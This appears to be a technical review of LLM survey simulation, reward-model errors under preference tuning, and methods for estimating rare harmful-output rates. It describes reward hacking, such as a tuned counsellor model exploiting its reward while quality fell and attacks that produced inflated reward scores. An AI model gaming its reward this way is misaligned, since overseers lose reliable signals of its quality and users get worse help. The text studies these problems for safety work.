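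In *Assessing the Human-Likeness of LLM-Driven Digital Twins*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) used ChatGPT-4 to create "digital twins" of 500 US adults, simulating each person from a detailed profile. The twins answered ten questions about distrust of the health care system on a five-point scale, and their answers were compared with those of 400 jurors in Philadelphia. The twins chose extreme options less often, and their answers had a smaller standard deviation on every question. On whether medical records stay private, the standard deviation was 0.32 for the twins and 1.18 for the jurors. The jurors were different people from those simulated and had answered about two decades earlier, so differences between the samples may explain some of the gap.

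The twins did give some extreme answers. When asked whether they receive high-quality care, at least 58% of them must have chosen the most trusting answer, because their average distrust was 1.42 on a scale that starts at 1. The jurors averaged 2.64. Wu and colleagues suggest that moderate training text and safety filters make extreme answers less likely, but they tested neither explanation.

Song and Hong (2026), in *Can Large Language Model–Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?*, found a much larger gap at the bottom of a scale. They compared 6,245 Korean adults with 1,300 simulated ones, matched by age, education, region and sex. Both groups rated how well they could do 14 tasks on computers and mobile devices. Real people chose the lowest answer, "not at all", for 21.5% of computer items and 13.7% of mobile items. The simulated people, generated with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b,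 chose it for 0.2% and 0.3%. Among those aged 60 or over with at most a primary education, 86.3% of the real people and none of the simulated ones gave the lowest answer to every computer item.

Rarity can't explain this result, because the lowest answer was common. A sampling cutoff can't explain it either, because the researchers used none and kept the temperature at 1. They also tested three preregistered changes. Removing an instruction to avoid stereotypes and reversing the order of the answers made almost no difference. Adding facts about each person's devices and internet use raised the share of lowest answers only to about 1.3%.

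Part of the problem was how the model converted facts into answers. For simulated people whose profiles listed no internet use in the past month, it gave the lowest answer to 17% of computer items and the second-lowest to 75%. Real people who reported the same gave the lowest answer to 78% of these items.

The top of the computer scale is a partial counterexample. About 11.2% of the simulated people gave the highest answer to every computer item, close to the 10.7% of real people who did. For mobile devices, the figures were 4.4% and 10.8%. On the mobile items, the middle half of the simulated people covered 97% of the range that the middle half of real people did, but no simulated person gave the lowest answer to every item, whereas 6.5% of real people did.

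Other studies have also found narrow answers. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) tested 37 models on questionnaires about work, and the median model's answers had about half the standard deviation of human answers. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) found that even answers based on richer profiles were narrower than human answers and used fewer of the options. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 simulation studies. Fewer than half assessed variance, and most of those found less of it than in real populations.

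There are exceptions. In *SocioBench* (2025), one of the four models compared, Qwen3-32B, tended to spread its answers to a sample of survey questions more evenly than real people did. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), fine-tuning on survey data raised the average variance from 0.06 to 0.09, close to the human figure of 0.10, but the full distributions still differed from the human ones on nearly all of the 22 questions.

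Simulating more people doesn't restore the missing severe cases. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation*, found that the mix of answers stabilized after about 50 to 100 simulated people, but its systematic error remained. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) found that repeated simulations of security experts gave nearly identical distributions, which still differed from those of real experts.

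Researchers can correct some errors with a smaller sample of real people, an approach that Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, call statistical calibration. In its simplest form, the corrected estimate is

average simulated answer + average (real answer − simulated answer),

where the second average comes from people for whom the researchers have both answers. To estimate the rate of severe depression, each answer counts as 1 if severe and 0 if not. If the model never produces a severe case, every simulated answer is 0, and the estimate is simply the rate in the human sample. The simulated people then add no information about severe cases, however many there are.

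### Comparing base and tuned models

*The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) followed one model through its training. The model predicted how World Values Survey participants from 12 countries answered six questions, using short descriptions of the participants. The table shows the standard deviation of the predictions divided by that of the real answers.

| Model | Spread ratio |
|---|---|
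| Llama 3.1 70B, base | 1.22 |
| Tülu 3, after supervised fine-tuning | 0.59 |
| Tülu 3, after DPO | 0.64 |
| Tülu 3, after reinforcement learning | 0.60 |

The spread fell mainly before preference tuning, and DPO then increased it slightly. This agrees with Karouzos and colleagues' finding on the diversity of Olmo 3's answers. However, the base model received text to complete while the tuned models received a chat prompt, which weakens the comparison. Some of the base model's extra spread also came from mistakes, since its predictions were further from people's real answers on average.

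One question comes closer to testing severe content, asking people to rate from 1 to 10 how justifiable it is for a man to beat his wife. GPT-4o and a version of Tülu 3 that Ziaei tuned further on the survey both answered "never justifiable" for every participant in the 11 countries where the survey asked this question. Participants' actual average rating in Kenya was 3.44.

Another of Ziaei's experiments shows that reinforcement learning can narrow a simulation even when the rewards come from real frequencies. The reward for each answer was the share of real people in that country who gave it. Suppose 60% of people answer yes and 40% answer no. A model that matches these shares receives an average reward of 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, while one that always answers yes receives 0.60. The model therefore gets the most reward by giving every simulated person the majority answer. In the experiment,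 which used a different model, Qwen 3.5 9B, the spread ratio fell from 0.73 to 0.21.

Some narrowing occurs without preference tuning or even a language model. In *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, conventional statistical predictors also gave answers that were too uniform. If a profile implies a 2% chance of severe depression, the best single guess is that the person is not severely depressed. Guessing this way for 1,000 such people produces no severe cases, when there should be about 20. *Beyond Averages* (2026) describes this pattern in simulated shoppers, whose answers resembled one typical response to each offer instead of a range. A simulator has to draw answers at random from the right probabilities, and asking a model what a person would probably say may not make it do this.

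Other comparisons of base and tuned models do not establish the role of preference tuning. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) drew ten answers to each of 200 factual questions from two versions of Qwen3-14B. The base version gave about 9.3 distinct answers per question and the tuned version 3.6, but the comparison does not separate the effects of supervised and preference tuning.

*SimBench* (2025) found that base models simulate people more accurately than tuned models on questions that divide people, but less accurately on questions where most people agree. A question about severe depression would be of the second kind, since 99.4% of adults don't have it. A tuned model could therefore seem accurate while leaving severe depression out, especially as *SimBench* measures error by total variation distance, which changes little when a model omits a rare outcome.

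### A test that would isolate the cause

A proper test would use copies of one model from each stage of training, as Ziaei did, but give all of them the same prompt in a form that a base model can continue. The prompt should ask for adults drawn at random from a population whose rate of severe cases is known. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 0.6% to 0.3%, researchers would need about 7,800 independent responses from each copy. They should count every refusal as a result instead of repeating the request.

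With an open model, researchers could calculate the exact probability of a severe score for any profile without sampling. The PHQ-8 has 65,536 possible sets of answers, and only 487 of them add up to 20 or more, which counts as severe. Software could add up the model's probabilities for those 487 sets.

The test should vary severity and rarity separately. Besides severe depression, it could include severe conditions that are common and rare traits that are harmless, such as eyes of two different colours. If preference tuning makes rare traits appear less often, whether severe or harmless, typicality bias is a likely cause. If it does the same to severe conditions, whether rare or common, a bias against grim content is more likely.

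Studies also need to vary the answer format, because nearly all of this evidence comes from questionnaires with short scales. *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (2025) notes that ratings span too narrow a range when models give them directly as numbers, and considers free-text answers that software then converts into ratings. Accident descriptions and storm damage forecasts would be useful additions because they have no top answer for a model to avoid.

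Comparing training stages would show when severe cases disappear, but not whether the preferences are responsible. To test that, researchers could tune several copies of one supervised model on sets of comparisons that differ only in how often the preferred response depicts a severe outcome. If the copies tuned on fewer such responses then produce fewer severe cases, the preferences are a cause.

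## Can a reward model judge severe responses it has rarely seen?

A reward model can often recognise a severe response as bad if it resembles something that raters rejected. It has little basis for scoring unfamiliar dangers, though more or better-chosen comparisons can narrow this gap by including more of the kinds of response it will later have to judge. Comparisons also don't show how much worse a catastrophic answer is than a merely bad one. Collecting more of them does little to fix this, because both kinds of answer lose nearly every time.

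### Too few severe examples

Suppose one in 100,000 of a model's responses is dangerous in some particular way, and developers collect 100,000 random comparisons. These contain 200,000 responses, so about two will be dangerous, and there is a 14% chance that none will be. If there are two, they will almost certainly appear in different comparisons, each against an ordinary response, so the data won't show which is worse. Gârbacea (2026) writes in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that even well-resourced projects collect no more than hundreds of thousands of judgements. Even a million random comparisons would contain only about 20 dangerous responses.

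A reward model scores every response, including those unlike any in its training data. If raters rejected instructions for one explosive, the model will probably give instructions for another a low score. But it may also score an unfamiliar dangerous response by features that usually accompany good answers. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives length as an example of such a feature, and a long, fluent answer can contain lethal advice. The usual check, accuracy on held-out comparisons, would not reveal the problem, because getting two dangerous comparisons wrong in 100,000 would lower accuracy by only 0.002 percentage points.

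Preference tuning then changes which responses the reward model scores. *From Approximation to Emergence* defines a "reward-model generalization gap" as the difference between the reward model's accuracy in predicting preferences on its training data and on the tuned model's responses. Suppose the reward model mistakenly scores the dangerous kind of response 5 points above everything else. Under the KL-penalty optimum, that kind would rise from 0.001% of responses to 0.15% at β = 1, 18% at β = 0.5 and almost 100% at β = 0.2.

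A reward model can also err in the other direction, scoring an accurate account of a death too low because it has seen few like it. Preference tuning could then remove such accounts from the generative model's output.

### Comparisons do not measure severity

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between two responses' scores is log [p / (1 − p)], where p is the share of raters who prefer the higher-scoring one. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) considers an obvious spelling error and dangerous medical advice, both of which nearly every rater rejects. If a good answer beats each of them 99.9% of the time, the formula puts both 6.9 points below it. At 99.99%, the gap would be 9.2 points. But the remaining 0.1% or 0.01% probably reflects how often raters slip or misread, rather than how many people the advice would kill.

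Real datasets usually contain only one comparison of each pair, so they can't measure these percentages. A single win is consistent with a wide range of reward gaps, and an infinite gap fits it best if no other data is considered. The gap the reward model learns therefore depends on how the network generalises from other pairs and on when training stops.

Direct comparisons between a bad answer and a catastrophic one would establish which ranks lower. If raters chose the bad one 99.9% of the time, the catastrophic one would score 6.9 points below it. But an answer with ten spelling errors would score just as far below an answer with one error if raters were equally consistent.

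Without direct comparisons between bad and catastrophic answers, the reward model has to infer their order from other comparisons, and the inference can be very unstable. Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, show that small errors in probabilities near 0 or 1 can cause large errors in other predictions. In their example, raters choose a good answer over a bad one 98% of the time and over a catastrophic one 99% of the time. One reward model learns the second figure as 98.01% and another learns it as 99.99%, so each is off by about one percentage point. The first then predicts that raters would choose the bad answer over the catastrophic one 50% of the time, and the second predicts 99.5%. (The paper prints 96% for the second case, but its formula gives 99.5%.) A real network also uses the wording of the answers, which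 may make its predictions more stable.

Training makes trade-offs between prompts, so it matters that comparisons don't record how much better one response is than another. Whitfill and Slocum imagine a model that corrects a critical medical error, an improvement worth 100 units, and a second model that is better on two other prompts by 0.2 units each. The second model wins two of the three comparisons. They prove that no algorithm can always find the most preferred model from comparisons alone. Two developers may agree about which response is better on every prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more. They would supply identical comparisons, so the algorithm must give both the same model. If only two models are available, each better on a different prompt, one developer will get the wrong model.

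The theorem does not apply where a single model can give the best response to every prompt, but trade-offs do seem to occur in practice. When Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 validation examples through a DPO run, the loss rose for 27% of them while the average loss fell. Some of those increases may be noise rather than real conflicts between prompts.

They propose asking raters how much they would pay to replace the worse response with the better one. They argue that a rating from 1 to 5 would not work because a 5 isn't five times as good as a 1, whereas $5 is worth five times as much as $1. Five raters stated payments for more than 25,000 pairs of chatbot responses and reported that this took roughly 6% to 10% longer than simply choosing the better response. The researchers then tuned one model on the payments and another on ordinary choices. On held-out pairs, the two models favoured the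 preferred response about equally often (51.6% for the payment-tuned model and 51.1% for the other). Weighted by payment, the figures were 56.7% and 52.8%, so the payments directed training towards the differences that raters cared about. The payment-tuned model was worse on style.

This is decent evidence that raters can supply a scale for ordinary quality, but much weaker evidence about catastrophes. Very large payments were rarer than the Bradley–Terry model implies, and the paper's example of a high payment concerns a reply that contained only a spreadsheet error message. The payments were also hypothetical. Most weapons instructions would harm people other than the rater, and what a rater would pay may be a poor measure of that harm.

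### Dangerous prompts and graded rules

Developers don't depend on random comparisons alone. They also write dangerous prompts on purpose and employ testers to look for failures, which can greatly improve coverage. If 10,000 of the 100,000 comparisons use prompts that produce a dangerous response 1% of the time, the data will contain about 200 dangerous responses instead of two.

Developers also supplement comparisons with explicit rules. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes an OpenAI method in which every prompt has a safety category, such as illicit wrongdoing or privacy, and every category has a written specification of what counts as unsafe. During reinforcement learning, unsafe outputs receive a penalty based on their severity, and outputs that follow the rules earn a reward for helpfulness. An earlier version rewarded the model based on whether it had correctly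 refused.

The harm judge in *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), for example, uses a scale from 1 to 5, where 1 is negligible harm, 2 is petty and reversible wrongdoing, 3 is serious non-violent crime, 4 is violence or large-scale harm, and 5 is catastrophe. The judge rates the harm that the response would enable, so a refusal gets a 1 however harmful the request was.

Together, these methods address the coverage problem well for dangers that developers can name, such as chemical weapons or malware. They only partly address the scale problem, because the numbers rank harms but don't measure how much worse one is than another. If training simply minimised the total on the 1-to-5 scale, removing five petty replies would lower the total by 5 points, more than the 4 points from removing one catastrophic reply. To avoid this, developers have to decide how many petty replies are as bad as one catastrophic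 reply.

Both methods can miss harms that nobody thought to list, including those that arise from innocent-looking prompts. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, point out that a scoring rubric rewards only what its writers had in mind. They also cite a finding that psychiatrists agreed poorly when rating chatbot responses with a shared, calibrated rubric, so expert rules may produce inconsistent scores even where they apply. A rule against harmful outputs also doesn't cover depicted outcomes, such as how often a simulated patient should die.

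### When reward errors have a heavy tail

Developers rely partly on the KL penalty to contain the reward model's errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that this protection can fail completely if the errors have a heavy tail. The name comes from Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people optimise for it. The paper writes the measured reward as

U = V + X,

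where V is the response's true usefulness and X is the reward model's error. Suppose the error gives U a heavy tail under the starting model. Then for any average reward, however high, and any KL limit, however small, there is a tuned model that reaches the reward and stays within the limit.

Take an event that has a measured reward of 1,000 and a probability of q = 10⁻⁹ under the starting model. Raising its probability to p = 10⁻³ adds about 1 to the average reward. The KL divergence is

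p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log[(1 − p)/(1 − q)] = 0.0138 − 0.0010 = 0.0128 nats.

At β = 0.1, the tuned model therefore gains 1 point of reward and pays a penalty of only 0.0013.

The KL divergence needed falls further as the event becomes more extreme. The table shows how much is needed to raise the average reward by at least about 1 with this method, depending on how quickly the probability of a reward above x falls as x increases.

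| Measured reward, x | New probability | KL cost if the tail falls as 1/x³ | KL cost if the tail falls as e^(−x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10⁻³ | 0.013 | 0.99 |
| 10,000 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.0017 | 1.00 |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.00003 | 1.00 |

The KL divergence approaches zero for the heavy tail in the third column. It stays close to 1 nat for the exponential tail, because the extreme events start out so improbable that raising them to a useful frequency requires a large change to the distribution.

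In the first row, the tuned model behaves like the starting model in 999 responses out of 1,000. If the remaining response scores 1,000 entirely because of error, the tuning brings no benefit. *Catastrophic Goodhart* proves more generally that, when V is light-tailed, average usefulness returns to its starting level as the KL divergence approaches zero. The proof does not apply if real harm also has a heavy tail, and the tuned model may then be worse than the starting model. If each of those rare responses did 1,000 units of harm, average usefulness would fall by 1. A tester who sampled 1,000 responses would have a 37% chance of seeing none of the harmful ones.

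The paper also proves that if the error and the true usefulness are independent and both have light tails, average usefulness rises without limit as developers weaken the KL penalty.

These theorems show which tuned models exist, but training may not find them. A run the size of Baldo and colleagues', with 200 steps of 512 responses each, samples about 100,000 responses. It would have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing an event with a probability of 10⁻⁹. Training could still reach the extreme response gradually if intermediate responses also earned rising scores. *Catastrophic Goodhart* says reward and KL divergence are more likely to increase together than the divergence is to shrink to zero.

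Developers can also rule out the problem by capping high rewards. Adding a floor for low rewards would bring back the scale problem, because every response below the floor would count as equally bad.

### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

*Catastrophic Goodhart* tested two reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a small OpenAssistant model based on Pythia 1.4B, and both seemed to have light tails. Each model scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model. The scores looked roughly normal, except that an outlier in Starling's scores for random tokens made that result ambiguous.

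A sample of 16,000 responses is unlikely to reveal anything much rarer than one in 5,000. The researchers therefore also ran an adversarial search, which changes tokens to maximize Starling's score. The sequences it found were extremely improbable and had modest rewards, so exploiting them would have gained far less reward than other changes to the model could at the same KL divergence. The search is better evidence than the sample, but no search can cover every sequence, and a stronger one might have found higher scores.

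A light-tailed score suggests, but doesn't prove, that the error is light-tailed too. It also doesn't make the reward safe to optimise, because ordinary exploitation of a reward model doesn't require a heavy tail. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) found that optimising against small reward models eventually makes responses worse. *Catastrophic Goodhart* suggests that this happens because error and usefulness are not independent in practice. The features that produce a large error may also make a response bad.

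### A penalty that responds to extreme changes

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, propose replacing the KL divergence with the Rényi divergence of order α, where α is greater than 1:

D_α = [1/(α − 1)] · log Σ π(y)^α / π_ref(y)^(α−1).

As α approaches 1, this divergence becomes the KL divergence. A larger α puts more weight on responses whose probability has risen by a large factor. In the worked example, where the probability rises by a factor of a million, the divergence at α = 2 is log(0.001² / 10⁻⁹ + 0.998), or 6.9 nats, about 540 times the KL divergence.

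They prove that a fixed limit on the Rényi divergence also limits how far the average measured reward can rise, for a range of tails that includes some heavy ones. The range excludes power laws such as the 1/x³ tail in the table, although a standard inequality gives a similar limit at α = 2 for any reward with finite variance. The guarantee covers only measured reward, so responses may not improve. It also requires a fixed limit. If developers instead subtract β times the divergence from the reward, the penalty in the worked example is 0.69 at β = 0.1, less than the 1 point of reward gained.

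The theory also covers best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the starting model and keeps the highest-scoring one. This can multiply the probability of any response by at most n. With n = 1,000, the event in the example would reach a probability of at most 10⁻⁶ and add at most 0.001 to the average reward.

Under a Rényi limit, the optimum gives exactly zero probability to any response that scores below a cutoff. This is a disadvantage for depicted outcomes, because a grim but accurate description with a low score could disappear, whereas a KL penalty would only make it rare. The same property would be useful for harmful outputs, as long as the reward model scores them correctly.

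To test the method, Zhang and colleagues had to make the rewards heavy-tailed artificially, since they accept that open reward models often look light-tailed on familiar prompts. They raised a small reward model's scores to the power of 6, 8 or 10 and tuned a model with 1.5 billion parameters on the results. At a power of 8, a score of 2 becomes 256 and a score of 3 becomes 6,561, but the ranking of responses doesn't change. A stronger reward model, not used in training, scored the tuned model's responses. These scores rose and then collapsed with a KL penalty, but rose and levelled off with Rényi penalties. Part of this difference may come from the Rényi penalties being stronger overall, because β was 1 throughout and the Rényi divergence is never smaller than the KL divergence when α is above 1.

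In a further experiment, heavier tails appeared without any such transformation. The researchers trained an attacking model to produce token sequences that an 8-billion-parameter reward model would score highly, even if the text was nonsense. The reward model did not see the prompt. Under a KL penalty, the upper tail of the scores grew heavier than a normal distribution's, and scores from a separate reward model eventually fell. The Rényi penalty reduced both effects. This shows that a real reward model can make extreme errors on inputs far from its training data. However, the attack passed raw token numbers between two models with different vocabularies, which ordinary preference tuning does not do.

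### Can developers repair the reward model?

The obvious way to correct a reward model is to find responses it overrates, add them to the comparisons and retrain it. Baldo and colleagues tried this with a model that plays a mental-health counsellor. They started with a reward model fitted to clinical psychologists' preferences, using about 30,000 training examples, and tuned a 35-billion-parameter model against it. The reward rose throughout training, but the model's score on MindEval, a separate test of mental-health conversations, peaked at 3.69 and then fell to an average of 3.39 late in training. The share of replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. When the researchers trained another model to write stories, almost all of its stories eventually contained the word "galactic".

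They also developed Dynalize, a method for finding such habits during training. Every five steps, a language model reads 32 sampled responses and writes a penalty for any bad habit that the reward seems to encourage. Another model checks every response against the current penalties, and each match subtracts 0.5 points. With these penalties, the counsellor's average late in training was 3.84.

To repair the reward model, the researchers used the discovered habits to build about 15,000 new pairs, which they added to the original data. Each pair had a rejected response that showed at least one habit and a preferred response that showed none. The reward model's accuracy on its test set rose from 78.48% to 78.61%. When they tuned a fresh counsellor against the new reward model, its MindEval score again rose and then fell while the reward kept climbing. Most of the habits this counsellor developed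 differed from the earlier ones.

The small change in accuracy doesn't by itself show that the repair failed, since accuracy on an ordinary test set doesn't reliably reflect errors outside it. The different habits suggest that retraining removed some of the old weaknesses, but others remained and tuning exploited them. The choice of new data may have contributed. Each preferred response had to score in the top quarter under the original reward model, so the new data could have preserved other features that model overrated. The study also covered only one round of repair, in one field, with a private dataset.

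The experiment concerned common faults of style and substance rather than rare severe harms, which would probably be harder to repair. Dynalize keeps a proposed penalty only if it finds evidence for it in responses to at least two different prompts. If a tuned model misbehaved in one response out of 1,000, as in the catastrophic Goodhart example, only about 0.05% of samples of 32 responses would contain such evidence. In a run of 40 samples, the chance that at least one would contain it is about 2%.

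Searching for a reward model's errors may work better than waiting for them to appear. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) uses the reward model to guide the generation of responses that it misjudges, which then become training data. The paper acknowledges that this method misses some errors on responses that should lose, the group that would include severely harmful ones. The search was limited to five candidates for each choice during generation because allowing ten or more found more errors but made the text less readable.

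In *Circuit-Aware Reward Training*, Liu (2025) proposes looking inside the reward model. Liu hypothesises that some groups of neurons, or circuits, specialise in rare cases and remain unreliable because they receive little training. Developers would compare the network's activity on rare and common inputs, find neurons that become active together on the rare ones, and alter their activity to confirm that they affect the score. They would then create training examples that activate the weakest circuits. Liu also gives a bound on the error for rare cases. One term in the bound is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of rare training examples, so going from two examples to 200 would reduce that term tenfold.

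This is still a proposal, and the paper reports no experiments. Its evidence for specialised circuits comes from earlier work on how language models process rare tokens, not from reward models. Developers would also need a set of rare cases to use the method, so they would still have to think of a danger before they could look for the circuit that handles it.

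## How can a rare harmful output be measured?

Once developers have named a danger, they can test a model for it, but a test in which nothing goes wrong doesn't show that the danger is absent. If each response has a probability p of being harmful, n independent responses are all harmless with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

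(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

If a test of n responses finds no harmful outputs, the 95% upper confidence bound on their rate is about 3/n, where 3 is −ln(0.05) rounded from 2.996. Finding none in 1,000 responses therefore puts the rate below 0.3% with 95% confidence, and lowering the bound to one in a million requires 3 million responses with no harmful outputs. The bound holds only for prompts and sampling settings like those in the test.

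A test that finds no failures doesn't show that the failure rate is zero. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites an evaluation in which a version of OpenAI's o4-mini had no failures of one kind in 2,800 trials, so the true rate could still be as high as about one in 930. In the paper's running example, a small open model called Qwen3-8B writes code to compare two secret tokens, and it fails if the time the comparison takes could leak information about them. Two thousand trials typically produced no failures, either before or after the researchers fine-tuned the model on secure code. The upper bound on the failure rate was 0.15% both times, so the test couldn't show whether the fine-tuning had helped. Showing that it had helped took a few hundred thousand trials.

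Estimating a rate takes even more data than bounding it. The relative error of plain sampling is about 1/√(np), where np is the expected number of failures, so an error of 10% requires about 100 failures. At a rate of 10⁻⁴, that takes a million responses. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) suggest about a million responses for a rate of 10⁻⁵ in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, which would yield about ten failures and an error of about 32%.

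### Repeating the same prompt

Many safety tests take one response per prompt, often with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) compared this with repeated sampling. They gave five safety-tuned models 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, with no tricks to get around the models' safeguards. Each model gave one greedy response to each request, then 10,000 responses at a temperature of 1. Another model judged whether each response was harmful.

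| Model | Harmful on one greedy try | Harmful at least once in 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B is the share of prompts that drew at least one harmful response, not the share of responses that were harmful. A prompt with a one-in-10,000 chance per try has a 63% chance of being counted. The greedy test therefore missed many prompts with a low but real chance of harm. It could also mislead anyone comparing models, because Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful responses to fewer prompts than Qwen2.5-7B when the number of tries was small, but to more after about 1,000 tries each.

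### Importance sampling

Ten thousand responses per prompt take a lot of compute to generate and are still too few to measure rates much below 10⁻⁴. Importance sampling needs fewer responses because it draws them from a substitute distribution in which harmful responses are common, then corrects the estimate for the substitution. Angell and colleagues used an altered copy of the model as the substitute.

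Write p(x) for the probability of response x under the original model and q(x) for its probability under the substitute. Let h(x) be 1 if the response is harmful and 0 if it is not. The rate to be estimated is

P = Σ p(x) h(x).

Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) gives

P = Σ q(x) · [p(x)/q(x)] · h(x).

This is the average of h(x) times the weight p(x)/q(x) over responses drawn from the substitute. The tester therefore draws k responses from q and calculates

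estimate = (1/k) Σ [p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)] · h(xᵢ).

Each term in this sum has an expected value of P, so the estimate is unbiased (correct on average over many repetitions) for any k. This requires the substitute to give some probability to every harmful response that the original could write. Software can calculate the weights exactly, given both models' token probabilities.

Consider a prompt with a true rate of 10⁻⁴ and a budget of 500 responses. Plain sampling finds 0.05 harmful responses on average. About 95% of such tests find none, and a test that finds one puts the rate at 0.2%, which is 20 times too high. Now suppose that half of the substitute's responses are harmful and all of these have the same weight. This weight must be 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. The tester sees about 250 harmful responses, and the relative error is

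√[(1 − 0.5) / (500 × 0.5)] = 4.5%.

Plain sampling would need about 5 million responses to reach the same precision.

Real savings are much smaller because the weights vary. Angell and colleagues report that importance sampling matched plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses, and that 500 responses were enough to estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁴. They also tried 20 harmless but leading questions for each of two faults, flattering the user and inventing facts. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger when the fault was rarer.

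The evidence is weakest for the rarest events because the reference figures came from only 10,000 plain samples. One harmful response in 10,000 is consistent with any rate from about 2.5 to 560 in a million. Angell and colleagues also excluded prompts from the accuracy comparison if plain sampling found no harmful responses. A prompt with a true rate of 1 in 100,000 therefore had about a 10% chance of being included, and if it was, its reference figure was at least ten times too high. The researchers acknowledge that the reference figures are less reliable at low rates.

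### Failures that the substitute rarely produces

An unbiased estimate can still be wrong nearly every time. Suppose a model's harmful responses take two forms, with form A making up a tenth of the total rate of 10⁻⁴ and form B the rest. The substitute produces form A half the time but form B only once in 10,000 responses. About 95% of tests with 500 responses will contain no B, and their estimates will be about 10⁻⁵, a tenth of the true rate. If one B does appear, its weight is 0.9, and the estimate is about 18 times the true rate. These errors cancel on average, but a tester normally runs the test only once. When B is absent, the tester also can't detect the problem from the sample, because the 250 or so A responses all have the same weight and the calculated standard error is only 4.5% of the estimate.

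Angell and colleagues estimated one model's probability of answering one request harmfully at 5 × 10⁻¹², which is too small to check by plain sampling. The estimate could be this low because the model is extremely safe on this prompt, or because the substitute model never wrote the kind of harmful answer that the original would write.

Another approach is to extrapolate from less safe models. In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Pernice and Aranguri take a less safe version of the model and a series of intermediate models between it and the original. They measure how often the intermediate models comply with a harmful request, fit a straight line to the logarithm of this rate, and extend the line to the original. For example, if the rates are 30%, 3% and 0.3% at three evenly spaced points and the original is two steps further, the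 estimate is 0.003%.

Pernice and Aranguri report that their method needed up to 30 times fewer responses than plain sampling and outperformed importance sampling. The experiment covered one small model, Qwen 3 4B, and 200 prompts. They kept the prompts that the model refused in all 100 tries and tested how well each method identified those it would comply with at least once in 100,000 tries. The score measured only how well a method ranked the prompts, so a method whose estimates were all 100 times too low would have scored just as well. Their version of importance sampling also used the less safe model as the substitute without further adjustment, whereas Angell and colleagues searched for a substitute that gave a low error. The method needs a less safe version of the model, and Pernice and Aranguri warn that the straight line is only an empirical pattern that may not hold elsewhere.

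Reichherzer and colleagues tested a method that extrapolates failure rates along a series of models, using labelled responses from only one of them. The method calculates how quickly the log probability of each sampled failure changes along the series, and the average over the failures equals the slope of the log failure rate at that point. In their running example, 124 failures among 1,024 responses gave both the starting rate and the slope. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rate found by direct counting, including some for rates of a few in 100,000. For each batch of about 1,000 labelled responses, the method also used roughly 1,700 to 2,600 unlabelled ones to decide where to measure.

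They also calculated importance-sampling estimates from the same responses. The table shows six of their twelve results for longer pieces of code, where failures can take several forms. The first column gives the share of the original model's known failures whose program also appeared among the failures sampled from the altered model. In the last two columns, 1 means the estimate matches the direct count.

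| Failures also found in the altered model | Direct rate | Importance sampling ÷ direct | Extrapolation ÷ direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.012% | 0.013 | 1.31 |
| 0% | 0.010% | 11 | 0.86 |
| 12% | 0.008% | 0.041 | 0.12 |
| 90% | 0.39% | 1.32 | 5.03 |
| 97% | 0.019% | 1.08 | 1.88 |
| 100% | 0.72% | 0.94 | 1.21 |

Importance sampling was very accurate when the altered model reproduced the original's failures, but it could be wrong by a factor of 10 to 80 when it did not. Extrapolation was usually more accurate in those cases, though it also had large errors in both directions. An auditor could not know in advance which row applied, because calculating the first column requires a large direct sample of the original's failures. Wide disagreement between the two methods is at least a reason to collect more data. All of these tests used one small model and short pieces of code.

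### Sampling only from the original model

Liu and colleagues avoid a substitute by using weighted ensemble sampling, a method from physical simulation. The software starts many responses at once, gives them equal weights that add up to one, and pauses at intervals. At each pause, it groups the unfinished responses by how likely they seem to end in the rare event. It then copies responses in the more likely groups and drops some from the crowded, less likely groups, keeping each group's total weight unchanged.

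Suppose that 2 of 100 unfinished responses look more likely than the rest to turn harmful, and that each response has a weight of 0.01. The software makes 50 copies from this pair and keeps 50 of the other 98. The copies split the pair's total weight of 0.02, so each has a weight of 0.0004. If 5 copies end in a harmful response and none of the other responses do, the estimated rate is 5 × 0.0004 = 0.2%.

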